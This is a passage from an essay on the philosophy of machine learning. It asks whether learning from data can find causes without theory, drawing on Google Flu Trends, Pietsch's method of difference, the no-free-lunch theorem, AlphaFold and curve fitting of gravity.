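A cause can also be uncorrelated with its effect. *Practical Problems of Statistical Learning* (Andersen, 2023) gives the example of a driver who keeps a constant speed down a road of varying steepness by braking harder where it is steeper. Someone who saw only a log of brake pressure and speed would find no relation between them and might conclude that braking doesn't affect speed.

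The same thing happens with the accelerator on a hilly road. To simplify, suppose that

speed = 60 + pedal − slope

where "pedal" is the extra pressure on the accelerator and "slope" is how much the gradient slows the car. A driver who always sets the pedal equal to the slope travels at 60. If small gusts of wind make the speed vary a little, its correlation with the pedal is about zero, although each unit of pressure adds a unit of speed. Adding the slope to the log doesn't help, because slope and pedal always change together and no calculation can separate their effects. The log would need moments when the driver got it wrong, or when somebody pressed the pedal for no reason. The better the driver controls the car, the less anyone can learn from the log about how the controls work.

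### When a forecast is enough

Correlation can be enough for people who only want to know what will happen and don't intend to change it. Calude and Longo point out that astronomers could reliably predict solar eclipses from regularities in old observations by about 1200, centuries before Newton. Nobody can interfere with an eclipse, and the solar system changes slowly, so the regularities lasted. A tutor could likewise use the Illinois survey to guess which students will fail, as long as students keep behaving as they did.

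A correlation alone may not show what will happen when someone changes one of the correlated quantities. Chinese doctors noticed in the tenth century that a mild smallpox infection could prevent a severe one. They had no theory of infection, but they confirmed the effect by deliberately infecting large numbers of people, which tested the intervention itself. Economic policy provides a less successful example. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth was slower in countries whose public debt exceeded 90 percent of GDP, and politicians in the United States and Europe used the figure to argue for cutting debt. According to Calude and Longo, other economists objected that slow growth may cause high debt rather than the reverse, and researchers later failed to replicate the finding.

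Forecasts also fail when circumstances change without anyone intending it. This is distribution shift, which also made the straight line wrong for the heaviest weights on the spring. Correlations that run through a confounder are especially vulnerable, because anything that alters the confounder's influence can break them. The best-documented example comes from Google, the company Anderson held up as a model.

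### Google Flu Trends

In November 2008, five months after Anderson's essay, Google launched a service that estimated influenza levels in the United States from people's searches. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues described the method in *Nature* the following February, in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publish the share of doctor visits that are for influenza-like illness, but one to two weeks late, and Google wanted a figure within a day.

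The team took the 50 million most common search queries and computed what share of all searches each one made up in every week from 2003. For each query, in each of nine regions, they fitted the model

logit(I) = a × logit(Q) + error

where I is the share of doctor visits, Q is the query's share of searches, and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) stretches proportions so that a straight line fits them better. That made 450 million fitted models. An automatic procedure, which according to the paper required no previous knowledge about influenza, ranked the queries by how well they predicted held-out weeks across the nine regions. The team found that adding together the top 45 queries worked best.

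All 45 search queries in the Google Flu Trends model had to do with illness, but 19 of the next 55 candidates did not. One of those was "high school basketball", whose season coincides with that of influenza. The 81st query was "oscar nominations", and including it made the estimates much worse. Basketball and influenza are correlated because both come with winter. Since this happens every year, testing on another year's data would not have exposed the confounding.

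The team then tested the final model on 42 weeks of data from 2007 and 2008 that they had not used to build it. Its estimates correlated with the CDC's figures at 0.97 on average, and at no less than 0.92 in any region. By the usual standards of machine learning, this was an excellent result. Ginsberg and colleagues wrote that the system was not meant to replace traditional surveillance, and warned that a drug recall or public alarm could distort its estimates.

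In the spring of 2009 a new influenza virus, H1N1, reached the United States. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, found that the correlation between the Google Flu Trends model and the CDC's figures fell to 0.29 between March and August. Google refitted the model in September with about 160 queries, and the new version reached 0.95 for the same months. But the data used to fit the new version included those months, so the 0.95 is not evidence that it would have caught the outbreak.

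Search behaviour had changed during the pandemic. Queries about complications of influenza, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, made up nearly half of the original model's search volume, but people typed them less often than the number of doctor visits would have suggested. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still followed the epidemic closely. The model used data on how often people searched, not why, and Cook and colleagues could only suggest reasons for the change, such as that people may search differently when they fall ill in summer.

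An independent assessment was harsher. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, compared ten seasons of estimates with official surveillance. For the whole country, the original model accounted for 91 percent of the variation in the weeks used for fitting and 64 percent afterwards. For New York the figures were 89 and 3 percent. The peaks of three outbreaks show that the errors went in both directions:

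| Outbreak | Model in use | Doctor visits at the peak (%) | Google's estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | Original | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Autumn 2009 | Refitted | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| Winter 2012/13 | Refitted | 6.1 | 10.6 |

Google stopped publishing its flu estimates in 2015, and the service became a standard example of overconfidence in big data. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, think that reputation is mostly undeserved. Earlier critics had compared Google's estimates with the CDC's final figures, which appear weeks later. Officials have to act on provisional figures, which also contain errors. Excluding the winter of 2012/13, Google's average squared error was about 2.5 times that of the provisional figures.

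Kandula and Shaman also showed that the errors were easy to reduce. They fitted a random forest that corrected each week's estimate using the official and Google figures from the preceding weeks. This lowered the squared error by 44 percent overall and by 80 percent in 2012/13, and made the corrected estimates more accurate than the CDC's provisional figures. The correction used no theory of why people search, so the result supports Anderson's modest claim. It also supports Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Twitter*, who had criticised the service but insisted that its problems were not inherent to big data. But the correction needs a steady supply of official counts from doctors, and can only help once the estimates have begun to go wrong.

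Even at its best, the service did not show how to control influenza. Blocking searches for bronchitis would not have prevented any infections, and nobody needed an experiment to establish this, because we already know that illness leads to the searches. In less familiar subjects, the direction of causation is often what scientists are trying to find out.

### Learning by the method of difference

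The philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch has argued since 2015 that many learning algorithms find causes, using a method scientists have used for centuries. Anderson and most of his critics assume that such algorithms find only correlations. *Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch 2026) extends the argument to large language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT.

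Pietsch distinguishes two ways of generalising from experience. Enumerative induction relies on repetition, so every additional white swan supports the claim that swans are white. Variational induction, which he thinks has the better record in science, draws on what happens when circumstances vary. Its main tool is the method of difference, which Francis Bacon anticipated and John Stuart Mill made famous. This method compares two cases that differ in a single circumstance. The circumstance is causally relevant if the phenomenon occurs with it but not without it, and irrelevant if changing it makes no difference to the phenomenon.

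Pietsch's example is a room with several light switches. Someone who flips them one at a time and watches the ceiling soon learns which switch controls which lamp, without knowing any theory of electricity or how the wall is wired. For Pietsch, a causal relationship is essentially one that lets people manipulate the phenomenon, as the one between switch and lamp does. The inference depends on what he calls the homogeneity condition, which requires everything else that might affect the lamp to stay the same when a switch is flipped. Things known not to matter, such as the oven switch, may vary. He describes a randomised trial as a statistical version of this method. It makes other influences equal on average between two groups instead of holding them constant.

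Pietsch argues that training a neural network gradually has the same effect as comparing cases in pairs would, because a network that mistakes an irrelevant circumstance for a relevant one will make errors, and training reduces errors. Suppose the network has to predict the last word of a training sentence stating that the English word "dog" translates to the German "Hund". In other training sentences, "token" replaces "word" and the answer is still "Hund", "French" replaces "German" and the answer is "chien", or "cat" replaces "dog" and the answer is "Katze". A network can get all four right only if it treats "dog" and "German" as making a difference and ignores the change from "word" to "token".

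Pietsch finds support in how companies build these models. OpenAI's researchers wanted text from as many domains and contexts as possible for GPT-2, an early language model. Developers also routinely delete duplicate sentences from the training data, which Google researchers found improves the resulting models. Pietsch argues that deleting duplicates would do harm if learning worked by counting repetitions.

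The argument comes with conditions, which Pietsch states openly:

- The data must cover all or most of the relevant combinations of circumstances, including cases in which the phenomenon is absent.
- The recorded circumstances must be sufficient to determine the phenomenon, or at least its probability. This is the homogeneity condition applied to data.
- Training must find a good solution, which it sometimes fails to do.

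The requirement of variation explains what is wrong with the driver's log, in which speed is constant and pedal and slope never vary separately. A beginner's log, full of mistakes, would be far more useful. The requirement also explains why Google Flu Trends failed in 2009, since the model's data came only from ordinary influenza seasons. So far the theory works well, and it improves on Anderson by specifying which data are needed, not just how much.

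Serena Galli, another philosopher, objected in 2023 that the data are often compatible with several models, as when two circumstances always occur together. Pietsch accepts this but replies that the uncertainty does not extend to what people can manipulate. A network can treat the two circumstances as a single unit, and he thinks its limited size makes such simple solutions more likely. His reply is reasonable for words that always appear side by side, but less so for pedal and slope, because a driver can press the pedal on a flat road, and then it matters which of the two is the cause.

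Pietsch uses an example to address confounding, which is a harder test. Rain makes the street wet and also makes people wear raincoats, so raincoats go with wet streets 95 percent of the time. He says an algorithm with data on both rain and raincoats will learn to ignore the raincoats, because relying on them even slightly would cause errors. This is correct if the data record rain exactly and rain alone determines whether the street is wet. If nobody recorded the rain, raincoats are the best available predictor, and the algorithm will learn to rely on them. If a faulty gauge recorded it, the most accurate prediction combines the gauge readings with the raincoats. In either case, more data of the same kind would not stop the algorithm from relying on raincoats, even though wearing them does not make the street wet.

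Pietsch can correctly answer that a missing or badly measured cause violates homogeneity, but an analyst then has to know that nothing relevant is missing. Pietsch says that people usually have "robust intuitions" about what might be relevant. He also argues that the success of language models justifies the homogeneity assumption for them in hindsight. Predictive success is weak support, because the raincoat model is right 95 percent of the time and Google Flu Trends reached a correlation of 0.97 on held-out weeks. It would be strong support only if the predictions stayed accurate after an intervention or a change in conditions.

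The table of students raises a further difficulty, because it can be complete and still fit both stories. It records drinking, attendance and failure, and includes every combination of drinking and attendance. By the method of difference, drinking makes no difference to failure among students with the same attendance. This is correct in both stories, but only relative to a background in which attendance stays fixed, and the ban on drinking would change attendance if hangovers cause the absences. Pietsch himself proves that a language model with the smallest possible error reproduces the relative frequencies in its training data. Both stories have the same relative frequencies, so training to reduce errors cannot favour one over the other.

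This difficulty doesn't arise with the light switches, because the person flipping them knows that the switch moved first and that the lamp didn't move it. If nobody had deliberately operated the switches, a log would show only that switches and lamps go on and off together. The method of difference gets much of its power from intervention, and an algorithm gains the same power if its data come from experiments. Without needing to know the mechanism, a company can learn what each of two versions of an advertisement causes by showing them to randomly chosen visitors, and a biologist can learn what each gene affects by switching off genes one at a time.

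Language models are a mixed case. The preceding text contains nearly everything the model needs to predict the next word, so homogeneity is easier to satisfy than in medicine or economics, although Pietsch concedes that the speaker's psychology and surroundings are missing. A user can also intervene on the text by changing a word in a question and seeing how the answer changes. But the relations the model learns hold between words. Pietsch says they represent relations in the world if the training texts are well chosen. They often will, because the model draws on causal knowledge that people gained from experience or experiment and wrote down, such as that rain wets streets.

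Pietsch's claim therefore differs from Anderson's. If Pietsch is right, suitable data can replace knowledge of mechanisms for many practical purposes, but they do so by revealing causes, which Anderson thought science could do without. Somebody must still judge which circumstances might be relevant and make sure the data include them. Pietsch doesn't regard such judgements as a theory of the subject, though many of his opponents do.

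## Whether learning from data can do without theory

Pietsch's opponents hold that nobody can learn anything general from data without a theory. Their argument is much older than computers.

### Sunrises, coins and emeralds

In the eighteenth century David Hume asked what justifies an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. A simple example is:

1. The sun has risen every morning so far.
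2. Cases that nobody has observed resemble the observed ones.
3. Therefore the sun will rise tomorrow.

The conclusion needs the second premise, which Hume argued nothing can support. Logic can't support it, because the sun could fail to rise without contradiction. Experience can't either, because inferring that unobserved cases will keep resembling observed ones, as they have so far, already relies on premise 2.

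Norvig makes a similar point with a coin. If it lands heads in 513 of 1,000 tosses, an analyst may estimate the probability of heads on the next toss at about 51 percent. This assumes that the coin will behave as it did before and that the price of gold has no effect on it. Norvig calls these assumptions a theory, using the word very loosely.

Even someone who grants Hume's second premise doesn't yet know what to predict. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in 1954 with an invented word. In one version, a thing is "grue" if somebody examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. If we extend "all emeralds are green", we predict that an emerald first examined in 2031 will be green. If we extend "all emeralds are grue", we predict that it will be blue. The date in its definition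 isn't enough reason to reject "grue", because people who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" (the same word with the colours swapped) would need a date to define "green".

A rule of this odd kind is sometimes right. The measurements for the thirteen lighter masses on the spring fit "stretch grows steadily with mass" and "stretch grows steadily with mass up to 0.7 kg and then stops" equally well. The second rule looks as contrived as "grue", but the measurements for the heavier masses fit it. Before those were made, only knowledge of springs gave a reason to take the second rule seriously.

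### No free lunch

In the 1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert proved a mathematical relative of these arguments, now known as the no-free-lunch theorem. Take a finite set of possible inputs, each of which has one of two labels. A learning algorithm A receives the labels of some inputs, the training set S, and has to guess the others. In its simplest form, the theorem is that for every A, and every S that leaves out at least one input,

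average over all f of error(A, f) = 1/2

Here f is the true labelling of the inputs, and error(A, f) is the share of inputs outside S that A gets wrong. The average weights every possible labelling equally. A more general version allows labels to depend partly on chance.

An example with only three inputs shows why this is true. Suppose a forager finds a mushroom that comes in three sizes, each either edible (E) or poisonous (P). She knows the labels of the small and medium ones and has to guess the label of the large one. She might follow a rule called Copy, which gives the large mushroom the same label as the medium one, or a rule called Reverse, which gives it the opposite label.

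| Small (seen) | Medium (seen) | Large (unseen) | Copy | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | E | E | right | wrong |
| E | E | P | wrong | right |
| E | P | E | wrong | right |
| E | P | P | right | wrong |
| P | E | E | right | wrong |
| P | E | P | wrong | right |
| P | P | E | wrong | right |
| P | P | P | right | wrong |

Each rule is right in four of the eight cases, as is any other rule she could adopt. Whatever labels she has seen, two cases remain. The large mushroom is edible in one and poisonous in the other, so her guess is right in only one of them.

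Wolpert concluded that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". By that average, the common practice of cross-validation, which picks the model that does best on held-out data, is no better than anti-cross-validation, which picks the one that does worst. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he applies the result to two scientists who choose from the same set of algorithms by different rules, and concludes that there is no a priori basis for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to the other's.

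Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, object to the equal weights. If all eight rows of the forager's table are equally probable, she can learn nothing about the third label from the two she has seen. Choosing equal weights therefore already assumes that learning is impossible, so it is no surprise that every method fails. Wolpert's answer was that anyone who prefers a different weighting has to justify it, and that for any two algorithms, as many alternative weightings favour one as the other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this only repeats the assumption, by giving equal weight to the weightings themselves. They also see no reason to suppose that any probability distribution governs which problems arise. Their objection seems right, but it weakens Wolpert's position less than it may appear to, because he never claimed that algorithms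 do equally well in practice.

A weaker result holds without the equal weights. For every algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. For example, Copy fails when only large mushrooms are poisonous, while the rule "large mushrooms are always poisonous" succeeds. So no algorithm can learn everything that is learnable from data alone. Each has an inductive bias, a set of stated or built-in assumptions that makes it prefer some generalisations to others that fit the same data. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), a survey by Ulrike von Luxburg and Bernhard Schölkopf, states that learning is possible only if one excludes some cases.

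### What an assumption buys

Suppose the forager assumes that if these mushrooms become poisonous at some size, they stay poisonous at every larger size. Four of the eight rows remain: EEE, EEP, EPP and PPP. Copy is right in three of them and Reverse in one. If the medium mushroom is poisonous, she can be certain that the large one is too. This assumption makes her two observations informative, but it didn't come from them. She must have taken it from botany or from experience with other mushrooms.

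Sterkenburg and Grünwald think most standard learning methods work like this. They take two inputs, the data and a model class, which is a set of candidate functions that the user chooses. The simplest method picks the function in the class that makes the fewest errors on the training data. A standard theorem of learning theory tells the user how good this choice will be. If the class contains N functions and the n training examples are independent draws from the same source as the future cases, then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen function's error rate exceeds that of the best function in the class by no more than

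√(2 ln(2N/δ) / n)

With a million candidate functions, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, this comes to about 6 percentage points. A method that picked the function with the most errors would have no such guarantee. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that, relative to whatever class the user has chosen, minimising errors is better justified than maximising them, and cross-validation is better justified than picking the method that does worst in cross-validation.

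The guarantee is of little use if the class is too large. Twenty yes-or-no features make about a million possible inputs, and the class of all ways to label them has 2 to the power of a million functions. For that class, 10,000 examples give a bound of about 12, which is useless for an error rate that can't exceed 1. Sterkenburg (2024) uses this to argue for simplicity in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam’s Razor*. A simpler class has better guarantees, although the mathematics doesn't ensure that it contains a good function.

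This account also changes the reply to Hume. The philosopher Elliott Sober accused him of a logical slip. Every inference from experience needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that every inference needs the same one. The forager needs to know something about mushrooms, but doesn't need a principle that nature is uniform. Sterkenburg and Grünwald adopt this local view but admit that it doesn't defeat the sceptic, because the forager's assumption also needs support, which will come from other inferences with their own assumptions. They still think the local view describes actual research better, since scientists argue about particular assumptions and hardly ever about the uniformity of nature.

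### The preconceptions of a random network

The assumption is harder to identify in neural networks, because the people who train them often state none. Norvig retells an old story about this. Gerald Sussman, then a novice, was training a randomly wired neural network to play tic-tac-toe. When the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky asked why the wiring was random, Sussman said he didn't want the network to have any preconceptions about how to play. Minsky shut his eyes and, when Sussman asked why, answered, "So that the room will be empty." He meant that a randomly wired network still has preconceptions, even if the person who built it doesn't know what they are.

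Norvig takes the story to mean that the network did have preconceptions, but Sussman didn't know what they were. If the random wiring left out the top left square, for example, the network would treat any two positions that differed only in that square as the same. Some other wiring would make it generalise differently from the same games.

Large neural networks often predict new cases well despite their great flexibility. Learning theorists measure the flexibility of a model class by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The forager's class has a VC dimension of 1, because it can label any single mushroom either way but can't make a small one poisonous and a larger one edible. The class of all eight labellings has a VC dimension of 3, and with such a class two observations give no information about the third. A large neural network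 has an enormous VC dimension and can fit its training data almost perfectly, so by the usual reasoning it should overfit badly, as the degree-12 polynomial did. The preprint of Sterkenburg's *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) acknowledges that the theory seems unable to explain why such networks often predict well.

The training procedure may partly explain this bias. Training usually starts from random weights (the network's parameters) and changes them in small steps that reduce the error. Several mathematicians have found that, among the many settings that fit the data, this procedure tends to reach one with small weights, which make for a simpler function. Nobody chose this preference or the kind of simplicity it favours, and researchers still disagree about what that kind is. If this is right, training a network without any stated assumption still builds in the assumption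 that simple functions are more likely to be correct.

Buchholz and Raidl (2022), in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, build a different picture of learning on this finding. The philosopher Karl Popper held that no number of black ravens can prove that all ravens are black, while one white raven refutes it. Science, in his view, advances by rejecting hypotheses and replacing each with the simplest one that fits the evidence. Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009) had already compared Popper's idea of falsifiability with the VC dimension, but Buchholz and Raidl think the comparison fails for neural networks and look at the steps of training instead. They find four parallels with science as Popper and his follower Imre Lakatos described it:

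- The network's layout stays fixed during training, much as astronomers don't question the optics of a telescope while they are using it.
- Each setting of the weights is a hypothesis. Training replaces hₖ with hₖ₊₁ if and only if the new one has a lower average error on the training data.
- The average covers all the data, so one faulty observation can't overturn a hypothesis. Popper wanted such a safeguard but never made it precise.
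- The drift towards small weights corresponds to Popper's preference for simple hypotheses.

They also name two differences. Scientists look for new observations that might refute a hypothesis, whereas a network is normally trained on the same fixed data repeatedly. The scientists' search is also active and sometimes creative, whereas training follows a rule.

The parallel between training and rejection is looser than Buchholz and Raidl suggest. The usual procedure computes the error on a small random batch of examples at each step, so it may keep new weights that do worse on the data as a whole. Popper also hoped that falsification would let science do without induction. Using a trained network still requires induction, since people use the surviving function to predict new cases, and Hume's question applies to those predictions. But their reading bears on Anderson's claim that algorithms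 can analyse data without hypotheses. If Buchholz and Raidl are right, training runs through a great many hypotheses, but a person no longer needs to think of them.

### Where assumptions enter

A bias towards small weights isn't knowledge of any particular subject. Philosophers who call machine learning theory-laden mean that it depends on prior concepts or assumptions about the subject, and they mostly point to what people do before and after training.

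Google Flu Trends selected its search queries automatically, but it still relied on knowledge about influenza, or on assumptions in place of it, in at least four ways. It tracked a category of illness that epidemiologists had defined. Its data were weekly figures for whole regions, which left out anything that happens within a week or a single household. Its model assumed that the relation between searches and illness had the same mathematical form for every query. Its main measure of success was correlation, which is a lenient standard for a health service because estimates that were always exactly double the true figures would correlate perfectly with them.

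The philosopher of science Sabina Leonelli has studied the data themselves, especially in biology. *The Immortal Science of ML* (Andrews, 2025) reports her conclusion that existing concepts, goals and background assumptions have already shaped the data at every stage of research. In the databases she examined, for example, curators have to label entries with biologists' own terms for phenomena so that biologists searching for a phenomenon can find them. An algorithm that learns from such a database therefore learns from categories that biologists invented.

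Andrews adds that measurement involves similar decisions. Before taking a reading, someone has to decide what to record, how strongly to magnify, how often to sample, and whether the quantity comes in kinds, ranks or amounts. Physicists cool their detectors because they know heat disturbs the readings. The numbers don't refer to anything until a person connects them with the phenomenon.

As Andrews says, none of this is peculiar to machine learning. Andrews worries that the theory-free ideal encourages the belief that machine learning has escaped all this. A 2019 report from the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute, for example, describes the standard scientific use of machine learning as a search for hidden patterns "without taking into account anything about where the data came from". Some philosophers, including Florian Boge and Mieke Boon, have accepted that the methods lack theory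 and concluded that such methods can't provide understanding. Andrews agrees that scientists have good reason to keep their expectations from deciding the result in advance, but thinks that scientists who try to remove theory altogether still rely on it and only stop noticing where.

### AlphaFold and a map of cells

Andrews supports this with a success and a failure. The success is AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Biologists want to know the shape because it determines what the protein does, but so many forces act between the amino acids that for decades nobody could reliably calculate it.

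Besides the protein's own sequence, AlphaFold 2 uses related sequences from other organisms, which it collects and aligns. Two distant positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein, since a change on one side of a contact often requires a matching change on the other. The program also looks up the known shapes of similar proteins. From all this it builds a table of relations between pairs of amino acids. It then refines the table and the aligned sequences together through 48 blocks of a neural network, using each to correct the other. A final module turns the result into atom positions, which the program feeds back through the network several times.

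AlphaFold 2 relied on biological and chemical knowledge at nearly every stage. The alignments of protein sequences it uses make sense only because related proteins descend from common ancestors. DeepMind's engineers designed the network around pairs of amino acids that lie close together in space. They also wrote an error measure that penalised amino acids that pointed the wrong way and chemical bonds with impossible lengths or angles. The judges of CASP14, a contest in predicting protein structures, could recognise the program's success because experimenters had worked out the same structures in the laboratory.

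The failure comes from single-cell transcriptomics, in which biologists measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of up to millions of cells. A popular procedure compresses the measurements to a few dozen dimensions, then uses the program t-SNE or UMAP to draw each cell as a dot on a flat map. Researchers interpret clusters of dots as cell types, and distances between clusters as relationships between those types. Advocates of the procedure recommend it as data-driven and free of human bias.

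Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it in 2021. In one test they applied the procedure to a shape whose structure they knew. The original was unrecognisable in the resulting map, which also showed groups that weren't in the data. Some distortion is unavoidable, because on a flat sheet at most three points can all be equally far from one another. A map of ten equally different cell types therefore has to make some look more closely related than others. Chari and Pachter recommend that researchers decide beforehand which feature of the data they want to preserve, and design the map to preserve it.

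The case shows that a method can mislead people who think it makes no assumptions. UMAP does make assumptions, since it depends on a measure of how similar two cells are, which somebody has to choose. By Andrews's own argument, every method makes such assumptions, so the contrast must be between assumptions that researchers examined and ones they overlooked.

The comparison is weak evidence that explicit theory leads to success. It fails Pietsch's method of difference because the two cases also differ in another relevant way. AlphaFold's designers could check their predictions against thousands of known structures, while biologists exploring unfamiliar cells usually have no right answer to compare with. A team that knew little biology might still have noticed its mistakes if it had plenty of known structures, and one that knew a great deal might have gone wrong with nothing to check against.

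### Building a model without knowing the subject

In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini argue that machine learning doesn't have to depend on theory throughout, and that people can build accurate models with no knowledge of the subject. They argue this even though they define "domain-theory" broadly, to include a field's laws, explanatory models, vocabulary and background assumptions, but not knowledge of statistics and engineering.

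They start with a model that does need domain-theory. Epidemiologists divide a population of N people into S who can catch a disease, I who have it and R who have recovered or died, and describe an epidemic by three equations:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

The first equation gives the rate at which infected people infect susceptible ones, and the third gives the rate at which infections end. The second gives the difference between these two rates. Epidemiologists need data only to estimate β and γ. The rest of the model comes from what they know about diseases. For instance, no term leads from R back to S, because the model assumes that people who recover are immune.

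A neural network has no such terms. Engineers choose a general layout, and a training procedure sets the weights. Termine and colleagues argue that neither step requires knowledge of the subject. The training procedure relies on calculus and works the same way for cancer risks and incomes. Engineers choose the layout mainly by the format of the data, using one kind for images and another for sequences, whether the sequence records brain signals or energy prices.

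Termine and colleagues call a step in building a model "theory-indifferent" if it can succeed without domain theory, even if some builders use theory for it. Choosing the variables used to be the exception, because it relied on domain theory. A psychiatrist who wanted to predict disorders from brain scans would first measure features known to be relevant, such as cortical thickness. Convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, take the raw pixels and form their own features by combining neighbouring pixels. These features often mean nothing to a specialist.

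Their best argument uses an imaginary network called Netty. An engineer trains Netty to detect signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, and is then asked for a model that detects arthritis in knee scans. The engineer retrains the same network on knee scans and adjusts a few settings if the accuracy is poor, all without studying knees. By contrast, the economists who applied the epidemic equations to financial risk had to assume that risk spreads between firms much as infection spreads between people, and only someone who understood financial markets could judge whether that was reasonable.

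Termine and colleagues also answer Leonelli and Andrews. They agree that data carry the concepts of the people who collected them, but they say these concepts enter before model building, usually through the work of other specialists. They call a model that inherits such concepts "theory-infected". They admit that AlphaFold's design used biology, but argue that one such success doesn't prove that every model needs it.

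They also agree that scientists need domain-theory to use a finished model. In an earlier version of the paper, Termine and colleagues (2024) describe a 2011 program that used 51 numbers to classify mutations as harmless or cancer-causing. Its builders compared its output with the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do. The mutations it classed as cancer-causing were associated with terms such as "growth", which experiments had already linked to cancer. The comparison let biologists describe what the program had learned in terms they understood.

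The Netty example is convincing, but the engineer gets more help than the story mentions. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide which knees show arthritis before the network can learn from the scans. Termine and colleagues can treat labelling as separate from model building, but then their conclusion depends partly on that definition. The no-free-lunch theorem also still applies to Netty. A convolutional network has a strong inductive bias, since it looks for the same small patterns everywhere in an image. This is an assumption about images in general, and whether it suits knee scans depends on what knees are like. The engineer can test whether it does without knowing why.

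Termine and colleagues also exaggerate how new this is when they contrast machine learning with traditional statistics, in which, they say, an expert fits the model largely by hand with the help of domain theory. Least squares has always been a procedure that anyone can follow, and it fits a line to data on incomes as easily as to data on a spring. The change is that an algorithm can now choose the variables too.

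### What counts as theory

Much of the disagreement comes from the word. Here are four things that people in the debate have called theory:

| What "theory" includes | Can learning from data do without it? |
|---|---|
| Any assumption that favours one generalisation over others that fit the same data | No |
| The concepts behind the question, the measurements and the labels | Not in science, though the person who fits the model may not know them |
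| Knowledge of the subject, used to design the model | Often, if new cases resemble the old ones |
| Statements from which one can derive many observations | Yes, if prediction is the only aim |

Hume, Goodman and the no-free-lunch theorem concern the top row. They refute the claim that learning from data needs no assumptions, but the assumption required may be as weak as a preference for small weights. They therefore don't show that every successful model needs knowledge of its subject, although Andrews sometimes seems to conclude this from them. Andrews's observations about data and measurement belong in the second row. Termine and colleagues, whose own thesis belongs in the third, accept nearly all of them. On this reading, the two papers contradict each other much less than they appear to, and neither supports Anderson, whose argument requires data to be enough in every row.

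Termine and colleagues leave open whether model builders ought to use domain-theory when they could do without it, and no definition will settle that question. They report that machine-learning researchers are divided. Some expect domain-theory to make models more reliable when conditions change, while others trust general-purpose models and automatic design. Termine and colleagues measure a model's success by its accuracy on new data from the same source as the training data, a test that Google's flu model passed before the 2009 pandemic. To find out whether domain-theory makes models more reliable, somebody would have to build two models from the same data, one with the help of specialists and one without, and test both in conditions that the data didn't cover.

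## What separates a fitted approximation from a physical law

Some critics object that even an accurate fitted model falls short of what scientists want. In Andersen's summary of their view, statistical methods "can only approximate the physical laws they attempt to discover". But this is not a serious fault, since hardly any laws of physics are exact themselves.

### Laws are approximations too

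Anderson himself wrote in *End of Theory* that Newton's models are wrong at the atomic level but still useful. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature*, the philosopher Michael Scriven had already argued more generally in 1959 that the laws scientists use are, with few exceptions, inaccurate and limited in range. In *Kolmogorov Complexity as a Hidden Factor of Scientific Discourse* (2013), the mathematician Yuri Manin gives the example of planetary orbits, which are ellipses only if one ignores the planets' pull on one another. Even with those pulls included, Mercury's orbit turns by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's law predicts.

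Norvig replies that Newton's law of gravitation is itself a trained model, because the constant G comes from experiments. This makes the difference between a fitted approximation and a physical law look like one of degree. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, he compares the law with a model that predicts each word of a text from the previous two. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, that model needs 10¹⁵ probabilities, while Newton's law needs one constant. He adds that a model can be wrong and still give insight. The ideal gas law, P = NkT/V, ignores the motion of individual molecules, yet it predicts pressure well, and physicists can derive it from the statistics of many molecules.

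If laws and fitted models are both approximations that take numbers from data, any difference between them must lie elsewhere. There are four main candidates:

- **Range of validity:** the conditions in which a relation stays accurate to a stated degree.
- **Untried cases:** whether the relation supports claims about situations that nobody has observed.
- **Brevity:** how short the relation is compared with the observations it reproduces.
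- **Unification:** whether it covers phenomena that seemed to have nothing to do with each other.

### A curve through three points

Let r be the distance from the centre of the Earth, measured in Earth radii, so that the ground is at r = 1. If we call the pull of gravity on the ground 1, Newton's law gives 1/r² everywhere above it. Suppose someone who doesn't know the law measures the pull without error at r = 1, 1.5 and 2, and fits a quadratic. The only one that passes through all three values is

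pull = (26r² − 105r + 115) / 36

| r | Newton's law | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.640 | 0.677 |
| 1.75 | 0.327 | 0.302 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.944 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 46.25 |
| 60 (the Moon) | 0.0003 | 2,428 |

Between 1 and 2 Earth radii from the Earth's centre, the quadratic stays within 8 percent of the true strength of gravity. Just past 2 it turns upwards, and at the distance of the Moon it gives a value for the Earth's pull 2,428 times as strong as on the ground.

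Adding measurements from the same range makes the extrapolation worse. A polynomial through eleven exact values of 1/r², at r = 1, 1.1 and so on up to 2, is accurate to about one part in a million between 1 and 2. At r = 10 it gives about 193 million, while the true value is 0.01.

If the analyst instead plots the logarithm of the pull against the logarithm of the distance, the three points lie on a straight line with a slope of −2, which is Newton's law. The line gives the correct pull at r = 10 and at r = 60. It is as much a fitted model as the quadratic, and both fit the three points exactly. The analyst got the right answer by assuming that the pull varies as a power of r, an inductive bias that happens to suit gravity.

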